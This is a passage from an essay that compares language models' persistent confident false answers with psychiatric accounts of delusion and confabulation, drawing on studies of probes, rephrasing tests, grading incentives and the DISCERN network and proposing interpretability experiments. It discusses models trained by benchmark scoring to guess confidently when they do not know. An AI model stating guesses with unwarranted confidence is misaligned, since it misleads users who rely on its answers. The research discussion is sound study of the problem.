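The model's error is closer to what Gerrans calls hyperfamiliarity, in which strangers' faces seem familiar, than to Capgras delusion, in which patients recognise a face but lack the usual sign of familiarity. The model has a sign of familiarity without the knowledge that should accompany it. The error also resembles a confabulating patient's misplaced feeling of rightness. A single familiar name sets off both parts of the error: associations with Karpathy's field supply the content, and the suppressed refusal allows the model to answer. Two-factor theory requires a separate fault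 in the check, but here the check works normally and receives misleading information.

### Missing, ignored or wrong

A warning can also fail in two other ways. The activations that accompany a false answer may look just like those for a true one, so there is no warning, or they may differ without affecting what the model says. These failures need different remedies, and only an unused warning closely resembles the second fault that Coltheart and colleagues propose, a failure to use available evidence.

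In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found possible cases of models failing to use internal signs that an answer was wrong. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, and the probes worked best on the tokens that contained the answer. The researchers then generated many answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. The probe sometimes selected the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one most of the time. This suggests that the activations contained information that the model did not use when it gave its usual answer.

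But a probe trained on one kind of question often worked poorly on others, so the activations may contain several specific signals of error rather than one general signal of truth. A probe might also detect that a question is obscure, which would predict errors even if the model had not detected a particular mistake. The known-name features are stronger evidence of a check, because changing them changes the answer.

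Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for high-certainty errors on questions that a model can answer correctly. They selected such questions, then made small changes to the prompt that should not have affected the answer. Some answers became wrong, and some of these wrong answers had certainty as high as the model's correct answers usually had. The researchers measured certainty in several ways, including the probability of the answer's words and the agreement in meaning between repeated answers. Methods that detect errors by measuring uncertainty missed many of these.

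In these cases, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the error, and the usual outward measures of certainty do not reveal it, though the model's activations might. These errors differ from persistent confabulations because the model answers correctly when given another prompt. A model's certainty in one answer therefore does not reliably predict how long an error will last.

Clinical comparisons help to separate the cases. Someone who learned a wrong date at school checks their memories normally but gets no warning. A patient with a misplaced feeling of rightness gets a wrong signal. Capgras patients who disregard the ring and their friends' testimony come closest to ignoring a warning, although their warning comes from other people rather than from within.

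### Words that a model did not choose

Source monitoring has a more direct counterpart in language models, because a person or program can insert text into a model's context and present it as the model's own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models could recognise such insertions. In one example, a model read a sentence about a painting and had to name a word that the sentence brought to mind. The researcher filled in "bread" as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the answer was an accident.

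The model could have disowned "bread" just because the word has nothing to do with paintings. Lindsey therefore repeated the test after adding the model's internal representation of bread to its activations from before the word appeared. The text stayed the same, but the model disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Adding the representation of an unrelated word did not have this effect. The model's judgment thus depended partly on whether its earlier activations were consistent with the word, not only on how well the word fitted the text.

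This is a kind of source check, and Lindsey found a way to make it fail. The reasons the model invented also resemble a patient's secondary confabulations. However, such abilities were unreliable. In a separate test, Lindsey inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in only about a fifth of trials.

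The result adds to the earlier finding that Gemma changed its answer less often when a prompt presented that answer as its own. Gemma could use the label in the prompt, but the Claude models had to rely on something else. Neither experiment shows that a model checks the source of an ordinary factual answer. A model that invents a founding date for a town chose that date itself, so a check on authorship would not detect the guess. That would require a check on whether the model had learned the date or guessed it, which the "bread" test does not measure.

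### Errors that survive rephrasing

The most direct study of persistent errors is by Kim and colleagues. They first examined how other researchers treat such errors. Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who responded to a survey, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

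The rephrasing test uses factual questions from two collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had to answer from stored knowledge, without documents. The researchers repeated each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five settings for the randomness of the output. They then sorted the questions that a model had originally answered wrongly into three groups:

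- In a recoverable error, at least one variation produces the correct answer. Kim and colleagues call this a semantic illusion, after the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two" although they know that it was Noah.
- In a persistent error, every variation produces a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt.
- In the remaining cases, no variation produces the correct answer, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once.

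About ten paraphrases were enough for reasonably stable labels. Changing the randomness setting had little effect on the labels. Llama's labels agreed across settings 85% of the time, even though its text was identical only 34% of the time. The number of persistent errors is still an upper limit, because another paraphrase could produce the right answer.

Calling an error "recoverable" can also overstate what a model knows. For a typical recoverable error, Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, particularly where there are few plausible answers. Kim and colleagues did check that the paraphrases gave no hints, by measuring whether they made the right answer more probable in general.

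They sorted the errors twice. The first time, every instruction only asked for an answer. The second time, they added an instruction telling the model it could say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, using only the original questions. Seven of these methods rely on signs of uncertainty, and the table gives their average results.

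| | Persistent | Recoverable | Uncertainty expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors missed, no invitation | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, with invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, no invitation | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with invitation | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

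The clearest result is in the last two rows, where the methods corrected about three in ten of the recoverable errors they detected but hardly any of the persistent ones. Part of this difference follows from how persistent errors are defined, since an error that survives every rephrasing is unlikely to be corrected by a method that resembles rephrasing. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears with methods that work quite differently, such as those that change how a model uses its activations.

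Only methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of persistent errors, about 20%, and even they worked better on recoverable errors. Xu and colleagues selected errors by confidence rather than persistence, which may explain the apparent conflict with their finding that retrieved passages removed high-confidence errors about as well as others. Kim and colleagues point out that outside knowledge helps only if it includes the missing fact. The low correction rate therefore does not show that the models kept making the errors after being given the right answer, as a deluded patient might.

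The evidence that persistent errors are harder to detect is weaker. Across all the methods, detection was slightly worse for persistent errors than for recoverable ones. The uncertainty-based methods showed practically no difference until the researchers added the invitation. These methods then missed half of the persistent errors, but only a few such errors remained after the researchers had removed every case in which the model ever expressed doubt. Methods that look for doubt would naturally struggle with those. The results also varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points around the 50.4% average.

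The type of signal mattered more. Methods that rely on uncertainty stated in the answer were the worst at detecting persistent errors, because a confident answer states none. Methods that compare repeated answers were the best at correcting recoverable errors, where the answers vary. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's activations were the best at detecting persistent errors, and they detected more of these than of recoverable errors. At least some persistent errors therefore leave a sign in the activations that does not appear in the answer.

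Inviting the models to say "I don't know" reduced the share of persistent errors from 36% to 4%, mostly because the models admitted uncertainty at least once. This also suggests that for many of these errors, the models had some sign of uncertainty that they did not express when simply asked for an answer, perhaps because training had rewarded guessing. But a model might also say "I don't know" simply because the instruction mentions it. The labels cannot rule this out because they do not show how often the invitation made a model decline a question that it could answer correctly.

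The remaining 4% could include both errors with no warning, such as falsehoods common in the training text, and errors like the one about Karpathy, where a familiar name gives a false signal. The rephrasing test cannot distinguish them, because in both cases the model confidently gives the same answer every time.

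## How training alone can produce confident false answers

A model that learns well can still give false answers. If its training text never mentions a fact, or usually states it incorrectly, the model will make errors even if it weighs and checks evidence well. The tests developers use may then encourage it to state those errors confidently. This is the main rival to the explanations drawn from psychiatry. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, presents the best-developed version.

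"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

### From judging statements to writing them

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. The first result of Kalai and colleagues is that pretraining produces errors even when every statement in the training text is true.

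The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and the other half are plausible false ones, picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are $|E|$ plausible false statements, the model counts as accepting a statement when it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of false statements in the model's own writing then has a lower limit:

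$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test items that the model misclassifies, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the training text and the share of its own output that the model classifies as valid.

A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead it to write false statements. If it accepts a false statement, it also writes that statement with a probability above the threshold. If a calibrated model rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text, a tenth of what it writes must also fall below the threshold. True statements cannot fill that tenth, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so most of it must be false.

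Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of four fifths of the people it may be asked about and gives all 365 dates equal probability for the rest. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date for the remaining people as false. This is wrong only for the true dates, which make up half of the test items for those people, so the model misclassifies 10% of the whole test. Each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If the model is calibrated, at least 19.5% of the birthdays it writes must be wrong, and a model that guessed in this way would get almost 20% wrong.

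The argument depends on calibration. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict the training text very badly. Kalai and colleagues show that if the calibration error $\delta$ is not zero, a model could predict the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, so ordinary pretraining tends to remove this error. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions fit this, since GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

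The bound does not make errors inevitable for every system. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise said "I don't know" would never be wrong, though it would imitate human writing poorly.

### Facts that appear once

The number of facts a model has to guess depends on how often each one appears in its training text. According to Kalai and colleagues, if a fifth of the birthday statements in that text are the only mention of that person's birthday, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

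The argument relies on a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. A birdwatcher who has seen 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species so far, should expect about a fifth of the next birds to belong to new species. In the same way, if a fifth of birthday statements concern people mentioned only once, about a fifth of future ones will concern people never mentioned before. Even a program with a perfect memory could only guess at those, so the argument does not require the model to forget what it read only once. Kalai and colleagues construct such a program, and its error rate is close to the lower limit, so the limit cannot be much higher.

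The guarantee is weaker for small collections because it includes a correction of $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training statements. In this example, the limit is about 20% before the correction, 8% with a million statements and about 19% with a billion. The result also assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as the facts in the text. Users would see far fewer errors if they mostly asked about Einstein, and more if they asked about their neighbours.

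This explains why a model makes false statements, but not why some of them persist. A calibrated model that knows nothing about a person's birthday would spread its answers over the whole year, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts. It would not give the same date across thirty paraphrases of the question. In the terms of the earlier dispute over definitions, facts missing from the training text naturally lead to arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

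Other causes can make errors more stable. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The word itself contains the information needed to answer correctly, so missing facts don't explain the error. The model processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and handles single letters badly. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells out the word and counts reliably. In the classification test, this would be a case where the model cannot represent the rule that separates valid statements from false ones, so its mistakes follow a pattern.

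### The economics of guessing

Post-training is partly meant to reduce false answers, and it could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know the answer should always guess, as a student should on an exam graded this way.

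Take a question on which the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the average score for guessing becomes

$$0.3 - 0.7k$$

which is positive as long as $k$ is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores 30 points under the usual rule and loses 40 if each wrong answer costs a full point. In the second case it should say "I don't know" every time.

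The same arithmetic can turn a changeable guess into a persistent one, although Kalai and colleagues do not discuss this. Suppose a pretrained model gives four possible answers probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and these are their real chances of being right. If the model picks answers in those proportions, it scores 0.255 points on average. If it always gives the first answer, it scores 0.3. Training that rewards the score should therefore push the model towards repeating its best guess. If it always did so, a measure of confidence based on agreement between repeated answers would show 100%, although the pretrained model gave that answer a probability of only 30%. The model's activations might still contain the information that it was guessing.

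Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of grading is in ten influential tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 hard questions from many fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that an unhelpful reply such as "I don't know" would get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors would get 5 or 6. At the time, every reported score on Humanity's Last Exam was below 30%, so a model that answered every question was wrong most of the time, but it lost no points for guessing.

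*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and would deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering would then raise the model's expected score only when its confidence is above the threshold. For thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Without a stated threshold, a model cannot tell how cautious to be, and the degree of caution that scores best would vary between tests. The paper recommends including these penalties in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, because a separate test for false answers would be outweighed by the others.

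A model with access to a search engine can look up missing facts, but when a search finds nothing useful, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

### How far incentives explain persistent errors

Kalai and colleagues base their argument on scoring rules. They do not train otherwise identical models under different rules and compare the results. Their survey of tests covers what leaderboards reward, which may differ from what developers reward in training. Other experiments provide some of the missing evidence.

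In the rephrasing experiment by Kim and colleagues, inviting the model to say "I don't know" removed most of the persistent errors, even though the prompt set no penalty for wrong answers. This is what one would expect if many of the errors were guesses, made because the original question seemed to call for an answer.

Training a model to abstain can also reduce false answers. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to admit ignorance, it declined most of the questions it had previously got wrong, but also many it had got right. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a lost correct one. If the two are equally bad, a model should decline only when it is less than 50% sure. The training in that experiment did not specify a confidence threshold.

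Most models had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, which means their stated confidence was far from their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues warn against reading calibration error as the rate of false answers. If a model always states 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when every answer is wrong and as high as possible when every answer is right.

Grading explains less about false answers that a model considers highly probable from the start. If a model gives a false date a probability of 95%, a penalty of 9 points for errors should not stop it from answering, so such errors must have another source.

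### Wrong, repeated and unfamiliar facts

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) examines causes of hallucination at six stages, from collecting the data to generating the answer, so "training" covers several possible explanations. The most obvious one for firm errors is false training text. Models repeat mistakes from their training data, and a model trained on the same falsehood many times will state it consistently, however the user words the question.

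Repetition in the training text can make a model much more confident in a false claim than the evidence justifies. Suppose one archive gives the correct founding date of a town, one article gives a wrong date, and eight websites copy the article. The training text then gives the wrong date nine times and the right date once. A model that learns to match the text will give the wrong date a probability of 90%. A reader who knew about the copying would count only two sources and give each date a probability near 50%.

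This is double counting, but the repetition happened before and during training, whereas in circular inference it happens while a person is reaching a conclusion. The model's weights contain only the outcome. The model does not need to reuse its own output to make the error, so deleting its earlier answer from the conversation would not stop it. Filtering out exact copies from the training text would help, but it would miss articles that reword the same mistake.

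According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. People know about these falsehoods and can correct them, but they are unlikely to pay the same attention to a wrong date on nine obscure web pages.

Fine-tuning can also create errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on new information at first lowered the rate of false answers and later raised it. A plausible reason for the rise is that the new examples also train the model to answer when it lacks the information. Suppose one example asks about a town the model has never come across and gives the answer "1842". The model can learn this date, but it can also learn to supply a date whenever it has none stored. That habit would weaken whatever normally makes it decline questions about unfamiliar names,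 and the model would then answer questions outside the fine-tuning data in the same assured style as the examples.

### DISCERN, a network that retold stories

Fourteen years before that paper on guessing, researchers produced delusion-like statements by changing how a neural network learned. In *Using computational patients to evaluate illness mechanisms in schizophrenia*, Hoffman, Grasemann and colleagues (2011) worked with DISCERN, a program that Risto Miikkulainen of the University of Texas at Austin had designed to learn short stories and retell them. It had separate modules for word meanings, reading sentences and stories, storing stories in memory, and retelling them.

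Discover's *Does. Not. Compute* describes how the DISCERN network learned 28 stories. Half were told in the first person, such as one about being a doctor in New York and liking the job. The other half were crime stories about other people, such as a gangster called Tony in Chicago. Each story also carried a code for its emotional tone. The network needed thousands of repetitions to learn the stories. To test its memory, the researchers gave it the beginning of a story and let it continue. IEEE Spectrum's *Schizophrenic Computer Points to New Theory of Disease* (2011) reports that before they damaged the network, it could store a story and retell it in different words.

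The researchers then simulated eight proposed causes of schizophrenia, including faults in working memory, word meanings, prediction error and the effects of dopamine. For comparison, 37 patients with schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder and 20 healthy people heard three stories and retold them a week later. The researchers recorded the kinds of mistakes each person made and adjusted each damaged network to match these patterns as closely as possible.

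All eight kinds of damage matched the healthy people equally well. Only one, called hyperlearning, matched the patients significantly better than the others. In hyperlearning, prediction errors made in recalling a story change the network's connections too much while it stores stories in long-term memory. The researchers produced this by training the network for longer and giving the extra training more weight, IEEE Spectrum reports.

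Larger changes do harm because all the stories share the same connections. A small correction to the story about Tony hardly affects the one about the doctor, but a large correction can overwrite part of the doctor's story, and correcting that story may then overwrite part of Tony's. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that hyperlearning mixes memories together and corrupts them.

The network confused the narrator with characters from the crime stories. In one retelling described by IEEE Spectrum, DISCERN turned a story about a terrorist who bombed a city hall into a story about itself. The researchers compared this to a delusion in which patients put themselves at the centre of events that have nothing to do with them. Extra learning in the module that produces stories led to these false first-person accounts, while extra learning in the module that stores them made the network drift from one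 story into another, which resembles the disorganised speech of some patients.

The researchers had not expected this result. They had hoped to support the theory that schizophrenia involves a loss of connections, but their first attempts, which thinned out the connections in the story generator, were disappointing. Ralph Hoffman, the psychiatrist on the team, told IEEE Spectrum that a model with enough adjustable settings can do almost anything, so an unplanned match is more persuasive than a planned one. His argument holds only up to a point, because trying eight mechanisms, seven of which failed, made it more likely that one would match by chance, and the match was to a single group of 37 patients. Uli Grasemann, who ran the simulations, said in a statement from UT Austin that the parallel was not absolute proof, and the abstract of his dissertation, *A computational model of language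 pathology in schizophrenia*, leaves the hypothesis to be validated by experiment.

The resemblance to delusion is also incomplete. DISCERN's task was to complete stories, which could not show whether it would give up a false version when contradicted. Its delusions were fixed only in that the same confusions kept appearing. A language model is fixed in the same sense if it gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of a question.

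### What hyperlearning suggests about training today

Hyperlearning is a psychiatric theory that also explains how training can cause false answers. When DISCERN retold the story of the bombing, it accurately produced what its connections contained, but training had corrupted those connections. The error did not come from an overweighted prior or a failed check. Prediction errors in DISCERN changed what the network had permanently learned, as they do when developers train a language model to predict the next token, whereas in predictive coding they change a person's current estimate.

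Several differences limit the comparison. DISCERN memorized 28 stories, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it seen only once or a few times. Pretraining with far too high a learning rate would make the model worse at predicting text in general, and its developers would notice. The birthday problem is also unrelated to hyperlearning, because it arises when learning works as it should.

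Fine-tuning is the closer match, because training a finished model intensively on a small set of examples resembles the extra training the researchers gave DISCERN. Fine-tuning on new facts can increase false answers. Hyperlearning could explain this, but so could the simpler idea that the model has learned to answer when it doesn't know. The kind of error would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that has learned to guess should invent details about subjects it never knew, while hyperlearning should make a model misstate facts it used to know and confuse similar people or events.

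### Where the predictions differ

Training determines all of a language model's weights, so any fault in how the model evaluates evidence also comes from training. The training account therefore competes with the delusion-based accounts only if it makes the stronger claim that the model evaluates and checks evidence soundly but gives wrong answers because of what it learned or what its graders reward. The table compares this claim with those accounts.

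| Observation | Training account | Accounts based on delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts attract firm errors | Those that the training text rarely mentions or often gets wrong | Also facts that the model has learned well |
| A reliable document contradicts the answer | Confidence falls as far as the document's reliability warrants | Confidence falls too little |
| Wrong answers carry a stated penalty | The model stops giving its least certain answers | If its check has failed, the model keeps answering |
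| The model can see its own earlier answer | Confidence stays the same | Confidence rises, if the model counts the answer as evidence |

Existing results on the second and third rows tend to support the training account. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, retrieved passages removed high-confidence errors about as well as other errors. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" removed most of the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues had found. The third row is limited evidence by itself, though, because a model that learned a false date from nine copied articles has no uncertainty to express, so both accounts predict that it will keep answering.

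The fourth row is evidence against the training account. Gemma became more confident when it could see its own first answer, and neither missing facts nor grading explains why. Defenders of the training account could reply that the model learned this from human text, but they would then be conceding that training taught it to treat its own answer as a reason to be confident.

Simhi and colleagues found that models made highly certain errors on questions they could otherwise answer, so missing facts cannot explain those errors. Kalai and colleagues could attribute them to a model that represents the problem poorly, as in the letter-counting example. But that explanation would fit almost any error unless someone first specified what the model represents badly and which mistakes should follow.

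## Interpretability experiments that could decide the question

Errors are easy to explain after the fact, so the accounts of persistent confabulation are easier to tell apart if each one predicts, before an experiment, what researchers will find inside a model and what will happen when they change it. For example, in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) started from the psychiatric theory that a mental disorder is a network of symptoms that sustain one another, and reported finding such networks in language models. They also had to consider whether the models were only playing a character or repeating patterns from text, an objection that any experiment on delusion-like errors will face.

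All five experiments in the table are proposals. Researchers have published parts of most of them, but usually with ordinary questions instead of persistent errors.

| Account | Measurement | Intervention | Supporting result | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overweighted prior | Log odds of the right answer against the false one | Steer towards the prompt, with and without a passage that gives the right answer | The error disappears only when the passage is present | The error remains, or changes without the passage too |
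| Circular inference | Confidence with the model's earlier answer visible and hidden | Block attention to that answer | The added confidence disappears | The added confidence remains |
| Failed check | A warning signal in the activations after a false answer | Strengthen the signal's effect | The model abstains on errors far more than on correct answers | No signal is readable, or abstention rises equally for both |
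| Auxiliary hypotheses | Separate estimates of the claim and of the source's reliability | Hold the reliability estimate at its earlier value | Trust falls instead of belief, and belief falls once trust is held | Belief falls as far as it should, or neither changes |
| Training alone | All of the above, in persistent and ordinary errors | All of the above | Matched errors of both kinds respond alike | Persistent errors respond differently |

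### Matching the errors

Researchers would first collect wrong answers and rephrase each question about ten times, as Kim and colleagues recommend, with little or no randomness in the output. Errors that disappear under some rephrasing would count as ordinary, and the rest as persistent. The training account predicts that the two groups will respond alike, but only if the model is equally confident in both and has equally little information about the right answers.

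To match confidence, experimenters can pair each persistent error with an ordinary error to which the model gave the same probability. Knowledge is harder to match because ordinary errors are, by definition, on questions the model sometimes answers correctly. One option is to list the right answer among several others and pair errors for which the model gives the right answer the same probability. Another is to use a model such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training text, and count how often that text states each fact correctly and incorrectly.

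A weak experiment can also easily seem to confirm a prediction of no difference. Researchers would need about 290 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correction rates of 20% and 30%. They should also include an intervention already known to correct ordinary errors, so that a failure to correct persistent ones can't be explained by an intervention that never works.

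Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) used nearly this design in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*. They sorted multiple-choice answers from three small open models by whether they were correct and whether the model gave them at least 50% probability. They then looked for attention heads that supported the confident errors and switched off some influential ones, typically six to eight. This improved calibration and maintained accuracy. However, their method does not exclude heads that also support confident correct answers, so it does not show that confident errors have a separate cause.

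*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), by contrast, traced inflated statements of confidence to a small set of components in the middle and later layers, at least 80% of which were the same from one dataset to another. One would expect this overlap if training had taught the models a generally assured manner. Finding a further component that mattered only for persistent errors would count against this training account.

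### Supplying the right answer

The test for an overweighted prior should begin without steering. Researchers would put a credible passage containing the right answer in the prompt and count how many persistent errors remain. If hardly any do, an overweighted prior can explain few of the original errors.

Researchers would then steer the model towards the prompt on the surviving questions, using a direction found on other questions. Each question would appear with the correct passage, with no passage, and with a passage that gives a new false answer. If the steering increases the weight of the prompt, it should produce the right answer with the correct passage, change nothing without a passage, and produce the new false answer with the false passage. A direction that led to the right answer in all three cases would be related more to truth than to the prompt's weight. The direction that Lou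 and colleagues found would probably do poorly on this test, since steering towards memory changed some answers even when there was no passage to outweigh.

A direction can also change a model's answers without representing reliability. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a coin with an unknown chance of heads to separate a model's estimate from the amount of evidence behind it. A reasoner who starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads after one head and one tail, and also after 20 of each. But one more head should raise the first estimate to 60% and the second only to 51%. If a language model has anything like precision, its activations should differ between these two prompts before the extra toss. Copying the relevant activations between the runs should then swap the sizes of the two updates. This last step is a proposal,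 and it would be a much better test of precision than any instruction to trust or ignore a document.

### Blocking a model's view of its own answer

In an experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), replacing Gemma's first answer with "xx" removed the added confidence. Blocking all attention to the answer would do much the same thing, so it would be unsurprising if this also removed the added confidence. A result where the added confidence remained would be interesting, because that confidence would have to come from something other than the answer itself.

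The size of the effect is more informative. Using the kind of data that already exists, researchers could check whether the added log odds grow with the model's starting confidence, as they would under double counting, or stay constant, as they would under a fixed bonus for consistency.

A narrower intervention can also show which part of the earlier answer matters. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own previous turn, for example in answer to whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed the log odds of its answer to a different question about chess. The two versions differed by a single token. In each model, the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" had a component that was shared across topics. Removing this direction from a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect in each of 22 open models, while removing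 a random direction left most of it.

Armstrong's result is the best evidence so far that researchers can selectively cut the influence of a model's earlier answer. It is weaker evidence of circular inference, because in the main version the model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult taking a survey. Someone's first answer is evidence about what kind of person they are, so a sound reasoner would also have changed its second answer. Armstrong did not test whether the effect disappears when the first answer is someone else's, as it did for Gemma.

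In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B withdrew about a third of its correct answers after a user challenged them. When the researchers blocked attention to both the challenge and the scripted reply that followed it, the model withdrew none of 220 answers. Blocking only six layers chosen in advance was just as effective, while blocking six other layers chosen at random had almost no effect. An experiment on a model's own answers should include the same control, comparing layers selected in advance with random ones.

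Written reasoning offers a longer loop, since a model may mention its intended answer several times before giving it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that accept images and found that masking these mentions made confidence a better guide to which answers were right, without changing accuracy. Masking random words had a smaller effect, but on mathematical problems it also did considerable harm, probably because it removed steps the model needed.

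### Looking for an unused warning

For a check to have failed, the model must contain a warning signal that it doesn't use. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to general-knowledge questions and asked whether each was correct. It approved 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers trained a probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. Among wrong answers, the probe distinguished those the model would approve from those it would reject with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability of the answer's words distinguished them no better than chance. Corrupting the answer's activations impaired the model's ability to detect errors, and restoring the activations at the line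 break brought some of it back.

These results show that the model has a check and uses it. They don't show that it ignores warnings, because the researchers trained this probe to predict the model's verdict. When the model approves an error, the signal has therefore, almost by definition, failed to indicate a problem. To find an unused warning, researchers would have to train a probe to predict whether answers are correct and apply it only to answers the model approved. If the probe could still identify the wrong ones, including persistent errors, the model would contain a warning that its verdict does not reflect. Otherwise, the error would look more like a falsehood that a person learned at school.

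The second half of the test strengthens the warning. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave the same model multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Steering towards low confidence raised its abstention rate to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. About two thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence and about a quarter from changes in how the model used confidence to decide.

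But the abstentions were hardly selective. Out of 100 questions, the model answered 93 under high-confidence steering, about 50 correctly and 43 wrongly. Under low-confidence steering, it answered 33 or 34, about 20 correctly and 14 wrongly. Moving from one extreme to the other removed about 29 errors and 30 correct answers. Low-confidence steering made the model more cautious in general, rather than more responsive to a warning about a particular mistake. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) comes closer to the proposed experiment because it tripled the activity of features linked to uncertainty in cases where Qwen3-4B had wrongly expressed certainty. The next step would be to repeat this on persistent errors and on correct answers of equal confidence.

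### Separating trust in a source from belief in a claim

If a model maintains a false answer by discounting the source of contrary evidence, its estimate of the source's reliability should fall while its confidence in the answer stays the same. Sound reasoners also discount sources this way to some extent, so the experiment needs a case where the correct amount of discounting is known.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) contains a suitable task. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue. A reporter states the colour of a chip drawn from one of them, but is truthful only 80% of the time, and the model does not know this figure. If a share $p$ of the red urn's chips are red, and of the blue urn's chips are blue, a report of "red" from a reporter with reliability $q$ changes the log odds of the red urn by

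$$\ln\frac{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}{(1-p)q + p(1-q)}$$

With $p$ at 0.8, seeing a red chip directly would add 1.39 to the log odds. A report from someone who is truthful 80% of the time should add only 0.75, and one from someone who is right half the time should add nothing. We can also solve the equation for reliability, using the size of a model's update to infer how reliable the model treated the reporter as being.

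Suppose the model in the proposed test is 90% sure of the red urn, and the reporter is equally likely to be perfectly accurate or guessing. The reporter then says the chip was blue. A sound reasoner would lower its confidence in the red urn to 83%, and its confidence that the reporter is accurate from 50% to 34%. A model that stayed at 90% and lowered its trust in the reporter far below 34% would be explaining the evidence away, whereas a model that changed neither belief would be ignoring the evidence.

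Researchers would train one probe for the model's belief about the urn and another for its estimate of the reporter's reliability, using prompts in which the urn and the reliability vary independently. They would then hold the reliability signal at its value from before the report. The belief should weaken if distrust had been protecting it. If the belief didn't change, the distrust had only accompanied it. Asking the model directly how strong a piece of evidence is would be a poor substitute. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), such requests produced exaggerated figures that often pointed in the wrong direction, and asking separately how typical the evidence would be under each possibility worked better.

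### The Fisher task for a language model

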